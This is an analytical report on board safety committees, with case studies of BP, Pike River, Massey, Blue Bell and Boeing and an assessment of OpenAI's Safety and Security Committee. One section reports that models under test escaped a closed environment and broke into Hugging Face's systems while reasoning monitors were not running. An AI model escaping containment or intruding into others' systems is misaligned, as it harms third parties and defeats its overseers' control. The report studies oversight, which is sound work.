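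### The chief executive as the only insider

Pressure for independence has left many boards with a single executive. By 2019, a typical American board consisted of the chief executive and nine to eleven independent directors, according to Wachtell Lipton's *Board Committees* (2019). A board whose only inside director is the chief executive is called a lone-insider board.

A board on which the chief executive is the only insider looks about as independent as it can without excluding them. *Home Alone* (Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues, 2017) examined these lone-insider boards at S&P 1500 companies. They were associated with excessive pay for the chief executive, a wider gap between that pay and other top managers' pay, more financial misconduct and worse company performance. The associations were weaker where stock analysts and large investors watched the company closely.

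The likely explanation is that the directors lose their other inside sources. If the finance chief or the head of research also sits on the board, the chief executive has to be careful about giving a one-sided account, because a colleague in the room knows the facts. Once those colleagues leave the board, the chief executive is the only director who knows the business from the inside. Directors may also find it harder to dismiss a chief executive when they haven't got to know a possible successor.

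As with most of these comparisons, the cause could run in the other direction. A dominant chief executive might push other executives off the board, and also negotiate high pay and take risks with the accounts. The weaker links at closely watched companies are consistent with either explanation.

The finding suggests that removing executives can weaken oversight, but the executives whose absence matters are the ones who could contradict the chief executive. This complicates the case both for and against giving the chief executive a seat on the safety committee. Adding only the chief executive would recreate, on a smaller scale, a board whose only inside director is the chief executive. Altman was the only inside director on the original SSC. The five employees on it could in principle have corrected him in front of the other directors, but they all worked for him.

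Having several insiders helps only if they can safely disagree. If the head of the safety group met privately with the committee and were protected from dismissal, the committee could have a second inside source without giving any executive a vote.

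## How have board safety committees worked in dangerous industries?

Official investigators and judges have examined several boards after fatal accidents. BP and Pike River Coal kept executives off their board safety committees but still had disasters. Boeing and the ice cream maker Blue Bell had no board safety committee when people died.

| Company | Disaster | Board safety committee at the time | Executives on it |
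|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Texas City refinery explosion, 2005 (15 deaths) | Yes | None |
| BP | Deepwater Horizon explosion, 2010 (11 deaths) | Yes | None |
| Massey Energy | Upper Big Branch mine explosion, 2010 (29 deaths) | Yes | The company's president |
| Pike River Coal | Mine explosion, 2010 (29 deaths) | Yes | None |
| Blue Bell | Listeria outbreak, 2015 (3 deaths) | No | – |
| Boeing | Two 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 (346 deaths) | No | – |

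### The duty to monitor

Directors of Delaware companies have a duty to monitor, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. They can breach it by never trying to set up a system that informs the board about the company's central risks, or by knowingly ignoring the warnings from such a system. Shareholders who sue have to show that the directors acted in bad faith rather than made an honest mistake, so most of these lawsuits fail early.

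In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to food safety. Blue Bell's ice cream had caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*.

A shareholder used company records to argue that Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety and did not require managers to report on it. Managers had received alarming reports before the deaths, but the minutes did not show that the directors were told. Blue Bell answered that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court held that this described the managers' work and that the directors had to make their own effort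 to oversee food safety. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) explains that a board that leaves compliance entirely to management may be failing in its duty.

The court also doubted the independence of another director, W.J. Rankin, because the family of the chief executive, Paul Kruse, had supported Rankin's long career at Blue Bell and helped to have a college building named after him. Rankin had once voted against Kruse on whether to separate the posts of chief executive and chair, but the judges thought that a man with such ties might do that and still be unable to decide fairly whether to sue Kruse.

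The court let the lawsuit continue without deciding whether the allegations were true. The duty is modest, and a board could probably meet it with a committee that includes the chief executive, as long as the directors genuinely try to hear about safety.

### Boeing before the crashes

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) concerned the crashes of two 737 MAXs, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor.

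Dennis Muilenburg was both Boeing's chief executive and its chair. No board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk in general, but according to the shareholders' complaint it did not deal with aircraft safety. The directors set aside no regular time to discuss the subject and had no rule about which problems managers had to bring to them. Employees' safety complaints reached managers but not the board.

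The directors first discussed the Indonesian crash together 25 days later, on an optional phone call. Muilenburg had assured them that the 737 MAX was safe, and they put off any investigation of their own. The judge, Morgan Zurn, ruled that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach. They alleged that the board had no system for learning about safety before the first crash and ignored an obvious warning after it.

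Muilenburg shaped what the directors believed even though the board had no safety committee for him to sit on. His reassurance persuaded them because they had not arranged any independent way to check it.

At that stage of the case, Zurn had to treat the shareholders' allegations as true. Boeing's directors then agreed to settle for $237.5 million, so they never presented their side at trial.

### The committee Boeing created

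Boeing's board formed a temporary committee on aircraft policies after the second crash and a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. The board removed Muilenburg as its chairman that October and dismissed him as chief executive in December. Boeing also had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the heads of the businesses that sold the aircraft.

Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) requires the committee to have at least three members, all independent directors. "To the extent possible", they should have experience in fields such as aviation, engineering or product safety. The committee may invite the chief executive to its meetings. It must also offer private sessions to people including the chief engineer, the chief aerospace safety officer and the heads of quality and manufacturing.

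At every meeting, Boeing's chief engineer and chief aerospace safety officer must ensure that the committee hears about significant safety events since the last one, even if no member asks. Members must get enough detail to understand management's decisions. At least twice a year, the committee reviews how the company handles concerns submitted through "Speak Up", its internal reporting system. The committee can also hire outside experts at Boeing's expense.

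It also advises on appointing and removing an ombudsperson for the employees who do certification work on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). These employees check their own employer's aircraft, so they may face pressure to approve them. Having independent directors advise on removal makes it harder for executives to get rid of an ombudsperson who takes the employees' side.

The committee reviews Boeing's safety systems and development programmes and makes recommendations to the full board, but its charter gives it no authority to ground an aircraft or delay a delivery. Its influence on executives' pay seems to have narrowed. Under an earlier charter, the committee advised on the chief executive's whole annual evaluation, but it now advises only on the safety part.

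On 5 January 2024, more than four years after the committee began work, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the panel during a repair and that four bolts were missing when the aircraft left the factory. The following month, a group of experts convened by the FAA described a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. It also found that employees doubted whether they could report problems without retaliation.

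Directors can't be expected to notice four missing bolts, but a committee with Boeing's sources of information had a good chance of learning that the factory often did work without recording it and that employees didn't trust the system for raising concerns. The committee may have prevented other failures, but the blowout is evidence that a board can exclude the chief executive from its safety committee, talk privately to safety staff and still not fix a factory within four years.

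### Pike River's directors waited to be told

Pike River Coal ran an underground coal mine in New Zealand that exploded on 19 November 2010. Methane is explosive when it makes up roughly 5% to 15% of the air, so underground coal mines have to keep measuring the gas and clearing it with fresh air.

Pike River's board had a health, safety and environment committee with two non-executive members, John Dow, who also chaired the board, and Raymond Meyer, a professor of mechanical engineering. Dow had spent his career in metal mining, and none of the company's directors appears to have had experience of underground coal mining, according to the Pike River Royal Commission's *Organisational structure*.

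The committee's terms of reference required it to review how the company managed safety risks, receive reports on significant incidents and monitor compliance with the law. It was supposed to meet every six months, but the Pike River Royal Commission's *Governance by the board* found that it had not met in the 13 months before the explosion and had scheduled no meetings for 2011. Dow explained the gap by saying that the whole board had been taking more interest in safety.

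The committee got its information from the health and safety manager when it visited the mine. Dow, who chaired the board, saw no need to hear from other managers. He told the commission that they could approach him if they were worried, for example at company dinners or barbecues. Few managers would raise the risk of an explosion with the chair at a social event.

Two outside reviews in 2010 could have alarmed the directors. In one, Hawcroft, a firm that assesses risks for insurers, rated a methane explosion as "possible" and repeated its 2009 advice that Pike River carry out a broad risk assessment. Dow knew about the review but did not read the report, and nobody briefed the board on it.

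The other review began after a professional colleague warned Dow about training and culture at the mine. Dow discussed this with David Stewart, an experienced mining consultant, who proposed checking whether the mine complied with the law. Dow referred him to Peter Whittall, the manager then in charge of the mine. Over eight visits, Stewart found that the control room had no remote gas monitoring, that ventilation structures were inadequate and that the ventilation shaft was impractical as an emergency exit. Dow never asked for Stewart's reports, though he later talked with him about how the work had gone.

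Methane exceeded 5% of the air six times over five days in October 2010. The commission questioned Dow about these readings and an earlier report of dangerous air circulation. He replied that such matters were for the managers at the mine. He had compared the separation between governance and management to the one between "church and state". The commission rejected this comparison because managers act on authority that the board gives them.

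The committee once recommended that outsiders audit the mine's safety systems, but it gave way when senior managers wanted to wait until the systems had settled in. The directors came closest to serious questioning at a board meeting on 15 November, four days before the explosion, when they asked the mine's general manager about safety.

Pike River's safety committee met the usual structural tests, since its members were not executives and could have demanded any report. They did not learn of the danger because they assumed that managers would bring them anything important. A rule like Boeing's current one would have put the methane readings on the agenda automatically, but it would not have helped if the committee didn't meet.

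### Massey's board knew about the conflict with regulators

The explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia was the largest coal mine disaster in the United States in 40 years, according to MSHA, the federal mine safety agency. Don Blankenship was the company's chief executive and had chaired its board since 2000.

Three members of Massey's Safety, Environmental and Public Policy Committee were up for re-election when the mine exploded. CtW Investment Group urged shareholders to withhold their votes from all three, Richard Gabrys, Dan Moore and Baxter Phillips, in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2010). Phillips had been Massey's president since November 2008 (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, *Mercier et al v. Blankenship et al*, 2009), so he was overseeing safety at a company he helped run.

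Below the board, Massey Energy had a management safety group called the Hazard Elimination Committee. The company told shareholders in its *Definitive Additional Materials* that the committee met weekly to review new safety violations and decide what to do about them. The chief operating officer chaired it and the other members were top managers, so people responsible for producing coal were judging whether their own methods were safe.

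Regular reports did not solve Massey's problem. An independent panel appointed by the state's governor blamed management for "frequently and knowingly violating the law", as quoted in EHS Today's *Report Slams Massey Energy for Its Role in Upper Big Branch Mine*. In 2011, when shareholders tried to stop Massey's sale to another coal company, a Delaware judge, Strine, also considered the board's role. He wrote in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative* that managers believed they knew better than the authorities and, "with board knowledge", fostered an adversarial relationship with regulators.

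Leo Strine, who later wrote the Blue Bell ruling, did not stop the sale, but he found that the shareholders had probably stated a valid claim that the directors had breached their duty to monitor, according to the Delaware Business Court Insider (2011). This preliminary view did not establish that the directors were liable.

Pike River's committee didn't hear about the danger, so better information could have saved lives there. Massey's directors knew that the company was fighting its regulators and let it continue. Massey needed directors who were willing to overrule Blankenship. Taking Phillips off the committee would have removed one conflicted vote but left Blankenship in charge of the whole board.

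Shareholders didn't force a change either. They re-elected all three directors the month after the explosion, with a record turnout of 85.4%, Schmidt reported in *US miners re-elect board members*.

### BP separated its executives from its directors

In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. BP's board had a committee of non-executive directors, the Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee, that monitored safety. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, none of BP's directors had a background in refineries or process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks).

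The refinery had suffered three major accidents in 2004, but BP executives still told it to cut its 2005 budget by a further 25%. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, concluded that neither the chief executive nor the board had overseen safety effectively.

The B.P. U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, led by the former US secretary of state James Baker, also examined BP's American refineries. It found that the directors had monitored process safety using information from management, which made conditions at the refineries look far better than they were. Executives had themselves misread falling personal injury rates as a sign that the refineries were safe from explosions. The panel saw nothing to suggest that anyone had acted in bad faith, a finding that BP quoted in a filing to investors. Reports passed up through management can therefore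 mislead a committee even when nobody intends to deceive it.

The CSB asked BP to appoint another non-executive director with expertise in refineries and process safety, and put that person on the board's safety committee. BP instead added several directors with relevant backgrounds and used an independent refinery expert to advise the committee. It had also reorganised the committee in 2006 and renamed it the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee. In 2016, the CSB accepted these steps as an adequate alternative.

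By 2010, BP had separated the executives who managed operational risk from the directors who oversaw them. The chief executive, Tony Hayward, chaired a management safety group called the group operations risk committee, while the board's committee still consisted only of non-executive directors. The European Commission recommends a similar division for AI companies.

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that BP had developed a robust system for managing risk after Texas City, but that Macondo did not benefit from it. BP was slow to introduce the system there and had not used its contracts to extend it to rigs owned by other companies, such as Transocean's Deepwater Horizon. In 2008, BP had drawn up a plan to divide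 responsibility for major hazards between itself and its drilling contractors, but did not carry it out.

BP's board could therefore have received an accurate account of a well-designed system that didn't protect the people on the Deepwater Horizon. A committee that reviews only a company's procedures can easily miss such a failure. It also has to find out which sites, teams or products don't yet follow those procedures.

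### Fewer injuries don't mean less danger

Three of the companies were reassured by injury rates or figures for time lost to accidents. Pike River's board received mostly personal injury rates and time lost through accidents. BP relied on injury rates at its refineries, and the CSB found that the company's policies still emphasised personal safety before Macondo. Massey told shareholders in 2010 that it had lost less time to accidents than the industry average in 17 of the previous 19 years.

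Injury rates mostly reflect frequent accidents, such as falls and crushed fingers. Gas leaks and explosions are much rarer and have different causes. A company that provides better gloves and handrails can therefore see its injury rate fall every year while its risk of an explosion grows. One of Massey's measures, the rate of non-fatal days lost, would not have counted the 29 deaths at Upper Big Branch.

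The Pike River commission thought that directors should have followed near misses, what managers did to prevent them from happening again, and evidence that gas monitoring and ventilation worked. A mine that starts recording its near misses properly will report more of them, so a director who doesn't understand the hazard may think that safety is getting worse.

Expertise on the committee therefore matters alongside independence. An independent director can insist on seeing more figures, but someone has to recognise when they are the wrong ones. A chief executive with technical experience might do that, but BP's executives misread the refinery figures themselves, so the directors also needed an expert from outside management.

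### Would a seat for the chief executive have changed anything?

Putting the chief executive on the safety committee probably wouldn't have helped at Pike River, because the committee wasn't meeting. The chief executive normally attended the monthly board meetings, where the directors could have asked him about methane or Stewart's reports. Whittall, who became chief executive in October 2010, had managed the mine and knew it far better than the directors did, and he could have brought that knowledge to the committee if it had met.

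BP is a better case for including executives. If Hayward had sat on the board's committee, its members could have questioned him more often about how far the new risk system had spread. But they could also have done that by inviting him to meetings, and he might have been as optimistic as executives had been about the refineries. The members would probably have learned more by talking privately with engineers working on Macondo.

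The Boeing case supports the opposite view, because directors who depended on Muilenburg for information accepted his assurances after a crash. But it is a stronger reason to give directors other sources than to exclude the chief executive from their meetings.

At Pike River, the directors had the authority to ask for more information but did not want it. This problem comes before the two raised in earlier arguments about the chief executive's seat, which are whether a committee hears about a danger and whether it acts. Keeping the chief executive off a committee makes it easier for members to ask awkward questions, but the board also has to choose people who will ask them and give those people enough time.

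### Why accident statistics are hard to interpret

A handful of disasters can't show whether board safety committees usually help. Comparisons across many companies are also hard to interpret, because companies often create these committees in response to accidents. Eugster and colleagues suspected this of social responsibility committees, and Boeing created its safety committee after two crashes.

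This can make a useful committee look harmful. Suppose there are 100 mining companies. Twenty are dangerous, with 8 injuries per 100 workers each year, and the other 80 have 3. Fifteen of the dangerous companies and ten of the safer ones set up board safety committees, and each committee cuts its company's injuries by a quarter.

| | Dangerous companies | Safer companies | Average injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|
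| With a committee | 15, at 6 injuries | 10, at 2.25 injuries | 4.5 |
| Without a committee | 5, at 8 injuries | 70, at 3 injuries | 3.3 |

In the example, companies with a committee average about a third more injuries, even though every committee works. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies with similar past records.

Comparing a company's injuries before and after it forms a safety committee can make a useless committee look effective. If a mine averages 3 injuries a year, has 7 in one unlucky year and then forms a committee, it will probably have about 3 again the next year even if the committee does nothing. A study would have to compare the mine with others that had an equally bad year but did not form a committee.

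The effect of independent members is even harder to study. Neville and colleagues linked independence to less misconduct, but they looked at whole boards and many kinds of misconduct. A company that appoints independent directors to its safety committee may also hire a better safety manager that year. If injuries then fall, researchers can't easily tell which change was responsible.

Injuries are common enough to count, but disasters, which a safety committee most needs to prevent, are so rare that even a large study could miss a major benefit. Suppose that companies without a committee have a 1 in 500 chance of a disaster each year, and that a committee halves it. If researchers followed 100 companies of each kind for ten years, they would expect two disasters in the group without committees and one in the other. But the group with committees would still have at least as many disasters as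 the other about 39% of the time, by chance. A study that found no difference would therefore be weak evidence that committees don't work.

### Inquiries see only the failures

Official inquiries avoid some of these problems because investigators can read minutes and question directors under oath. They can explain how a particular committee failed, which injury rates cannot show. But they investigate companies where something went wrong, so they seldom cover committees that prevented an accident.

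In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies in dangerous industries, 900 have a board safety committee. Over ten years, 1% of the companies with a committee have a disaster, compared with 3% of those without, which makes nine disasters at companies with a committee and three at companies without. Companies with a committee have a third of the risk, but someone who read all 12 inquiry reports would find a committee in three-quarters of them and might conclude that the committees were useless.

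The same caution applies to Dow's failure to read the Hawcroft report, inexcusable as it looks now. Hawcroft carries out more than 150 such surveys a year, and the boards of mines that never explode may also leave their reports unread. To learn how much leaving reports unread adds to the danger, investigators would need to know how common it is at safe mines.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators know which of a company's many problems led to the deaths, while directors had to spot it among others such as late equipment, staff turnover and shortages of money. This is a better excuse for a committee that studied the evidence and misjudged it than for Pike River's, which had not met for 13 months.

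## What has OpenAI's safety committee done without its chief executive?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has worked without Sam Altman since September 2024. In 2025, two state attorneys general secured written commitments that the committee could stop a release. Its chair has since testified that the committee formally requested delays twice. Altman, or someone he designates, still makes management's decision on each release, and OpenAI has published little about how the committee reviews those decisions.

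### The power to stop a release

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed for changes, and OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. It completed the revised restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business.

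The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the SSC inside the Foundation. It requires the Foundation and the business to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. This last power matters because executives have the final say on the thresholds, so a committee that could only enforce them would have to accept the level of risk that executives chose.

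The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same powers. When OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay releases, it was unclear whether the committee could do so if the rest of the board disagreed. Both states' terms now give the authority to the committee itself. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes that authority, but doesn't need his consent.

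On safety and security questions, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (broadly, AI that can match people at most work) benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. Directors at Tern, the invented AI company, could weigh the revenue lost in a six-week delay against the danger of launching, but members of OpenAI's SSC may not. They could still argue that a delay would harm the mission by letting a less careful competitor get ahead. Like the profit argument that the rule excludes, this argument usually favours an earlier launch.

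Not For Private Gain, a coalition that criticised the restructuring, says in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general could intervene if, for commercial reasons, the committee failed to halt a dangerous release. In practice, the attorneys general would first have to find out what the committee knew and why it acted as it did.

### Altman could rejoin the committee

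The memorandum restricts only who may chair the SSC, requiring a director of the Foundation who doesn't sit on the board of the business. Zico Kolter, the machine learning professor who has led the committee since 2024, qualifies. He may observe every board and committee meeting of the business, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any further information they get about AI safety. Altman therefore can't tell the other directors something and withhold it from Kolter, though managers still prepare most of what a board reads.

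Altman sits on both boards, so he can't chair the SSC, but the memorandum doesn't prevent him from rejoining it as an ordinary member. The memorandum requires three of the business's committees to consist entirely of independent directors: audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. These are roughly the committees that stock exchange rules bar executives from joining. The memorandum has no such requirement for the SSC, even though Altman's seat on it had been controversial.

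OpenAI described the SSC as independent in 2024, and an unpublished board resolution from 15 September that year may restrict its membership. If it doesn't, the Foundation's board could probably put Altman back on the committee by an ordinary vote. California would be entitled to advance notice only if his return counted as a material change to the committee's authority. Delaware expects notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which is broader and might cover his return.

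The memorandum also requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. The business's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so an employee of the business helps teach directors how to keep its interests out of their decisions for the Foundation.

### How a release decision reaches the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. It addresses biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during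 development.

Employees test the model and send a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a management group. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or needs more testing. If the model has crossed one, the group reviews a second report on the planned safeguards. It then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards.

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone they designate. That person makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The SSC can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

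| Stage | Who acts | The chief executive's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Employees | Provides the resources |
| Recommendation | Safety Advisory Group | Appoints its members and chair; can decide without it |
| Decision to release | Chief executive or a designated person | Makes the decision or chooses who does |
| Review | SSC | Has no vote, but leadership supplies the reports |
| Reversal | Board under the framework; SSC under the 2025 agreements | Has one vote on the full board |

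Altman's influence is strongest before the SSC gets involved. Members of the Safety Advisory Group serve for one year, so he could remove a difficult member by letting their term end. The group's chair settles any disagreement, and the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the SSC that members disagreed. The SSC might therefore receive a confident recommendation from a group that was almost evenly split.

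The framework and the memorandum also suggest different defaults. Under the framework, the SSC "can review" a decision, which implies that a release goes ahead unless directors step in. Under the memorandum's approval right, a release should wait until they agree. The difference would matter most in a tied vote. Kolter mentioned a "final review" by the committee in his testimony, so members probably examine at least some models before release. The contract that would show which default applies is not public.

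OpenAI wrote the framework before the restructuring and had not updated it by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). In May 2026, the company published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it weaker, partly because it omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI (2026) had already addressed this kind of concern, saying that the older framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. But California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, while much of the procedure that informs the SSC appears only in the older one.

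### Two formal delays

On 12 May 2026, Kolter gave the best public evidence about the committee's work when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that "we sort of formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. On many other occasions, the committee delayed a model by asking questions or requesting more data before its final review. He also testified that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

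By Kolter's account, the SSC asked for delays and got them, which is evidence that it does more than receive reports. Pike River's committee, by contrast, gave way to managers over an outside audit. Kolter became the SSC's chair in September 2024, so he was presumably describing the period after Altman left the committee.

We may learn more from the informal delays than from the formal ones. They suggest that members read the evidence closely enough to notice gaps, and that OpenAI holds a release while it fills them. But they could also mean that management often sends the committee incomplete evidence.

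The lack of resistance is harder to interpret. Altman and his colleagues may have shared the committee's concerns, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept. A delay that the chief executive opposed would be the strongest evidence of independence, but Kolter described none.

In the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, he doesn't identify the models, say how long the delays lasted or explain what OpenAI changed in the meantime. Two formal delays would suggest a demanding committee if it had done ten reviews, but not if it had done a hundred. Even with all this information, it would be hard to attribute the delays to Altman's absence, because the committee gained its powers and its expert chair on the day he left.

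### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was training and testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation.

Overseeing such an inquiry is a normal task for a board committee, but here the SSC was partly reviewing itself, because it was already responsible for overseeing OpenAI's safety practices during development. A thorough investigation would have to cover what its members knew beforehand and whether they should have asked for more information.

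According to Not For Private Gain's chronology, employees noticed unusual behaviour in May but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". It is not public whether anyone told the SSC about these warning signs. If nobody did, the reporting line failed, and if someone did, the committee may have made the same misjudgement as the staff.

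OpenAI also acknowledged that the automated monitors for its models' written reasoning did not run on the tests involved. BP had a similar problem at Macondo, where it had not extended its improved risk management system to the drilling rig. OpenAI's directors could have read a sound monitoring policy without learning which tests it did not cover.

METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, published their own investigation in August. It examined how the AI agents behaved, so it doesn't show what the directors knew. California's attorney general is also investigating the incident, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring agreements. That investigation might establish when the committee first heard of a problem.

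The SSC's best-known power is to halt a release, but the incident showed that this can't contain a model that escapes during testing. The memorandum doesn't expressly let the committee stop training or internal tests, though it does give the committee oversight of "model development and deployment". The approval right may extend to training, depending on the contract's wording.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release. A committee that focuses on launches would act too late to check the protections for research and internal use.

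### The August slowdown and Astra

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was tightening its safety practices. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the change to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

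On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development in this situation until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August without updating the framework, and was improvising safeguards for Astra.

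OpenAI can answer that it did slow down. It imposed stricter security on work involving Astra and kept many training and testing tasks paused until they met the new standard. It also announced the safeguards it was using, which arguably satisfies the purpose of the rule even though they were not yet in the framework. But the company decided what would count as adequate when it already had a model waiting. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its practices during training.

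The SSC's part in these decisions is unclear. It may have ordered the pause and approved the restart, or Altman may have made both decisions and informed the committee afterwards. It is also unclear whether the committee voted on Astra's release. If management chose to slow down on its own, the episode is evidence of the executives' caution but provides little evidence about the committee's oversight.

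### Part-time directors and borrowed staff

The SSC consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the business. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations. In September, it still had no chief executive of its own.

About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial. If the committee had five members who each spent two days a month on its work, they would have ten days a month to oversee about 4,000 days of work by the safety staff. Directors don't need to repeat that work, but they need help deciding which small part of it to examine.

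OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, testified that the business "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain read this as a sign that OpenAI overlooks the Foundation's role as overseer. The criticism is somewhat harsh, because Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation had staff for safety research. A board committee can rely on the company's researchers, as an audit committee relies on the company's accountants, but an audit committee also has an outside auditor who reports to it.

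The SSC can get help through the memorandum, which requires the business to give the Foundation the employees, models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The *OpenAI Report Card* overstates this clause by calling it a specific duty to staff the SSC, because it covers the Foundation's needs in general.

Employees lent to the committee would still depend on the company for their careers, and might hesitate to criticise managers they will soon work for again. Boeing's safety committee can hire outside experts at the company's expense, but it is not public whether the SSC has a budget for this.

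The teams that supply the evidence have also changed repeatedly. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The head of safety systems also announced in July that he was leaving. Lopatto and Field reported Kolter's testimony that other teams had taken over some research from two groups that OpenAI dissolved earlier. That may preserve the research, but directors then have to work out whom to ask about it.

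### Most directors serve on both boards

By late 2026, the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the board of the business. The other two were Kolter and the newest director, Paul Christiano. Altman was the only director on either board who worked for OpenAI, so both were lone-insider boards.

Directors who serve on both boards have to supervise decisions they may have helped make. The Foundation can appoint and remove directors of the business, but its directors would mostly be removing themselves. Other shareholders can also remove directors of the business by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain. An SSC member on both boards could therefore lose their seat on the business's board for being too cautious, but this doesn't apply to Kolter, who isn't on that board.

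The Foundation has a financial interest of its own. Its stake in the business was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, so a delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost it about $1.3 billion on paper. It will also receive extra shares if the business's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the SSC favour speed. The mission-only rule is supposed to prevent that, but a director could sincerely believe that a richer charity serves the mission better.

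Some directors also have personal interests at stake. Not For Private Gain lists commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the ten directors who served before Christiano joined. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, lead financial companies that are OpenAI customers.

This count may overstate the SSC's conflicts of interest. Of the committee's four members in September 2024, only Adam D'Angelo is on the list. His company, Quora, is a major customer through its chatbot platform, Poe. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, he also has shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. He voted to fire Altman in 2023, which shows he can oppose the chief executive, but he also benefits in several ways if OpenAI grows.

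OpenAI has some safeguards that address these doubts, including the mission-only rule, the annual training and a chair who isn't on the board of the business. The memorandum also requires most directors of the business to be independent, but that board decides who counts as independent, so directors judge whether one another's outside interests matter.

### Paul Christiano joins

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would fill that role and join the SSC. He can observe meetings of the business's board but cannot vote.

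Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on testing advanced models for the US government. His appointment gave the committee a member who understands the technical evidence and has worked inside the company. He had left OpenAI about five years earlier, and the UK Corporate Governance Code treats past employment as a likely threat to independence for five years.

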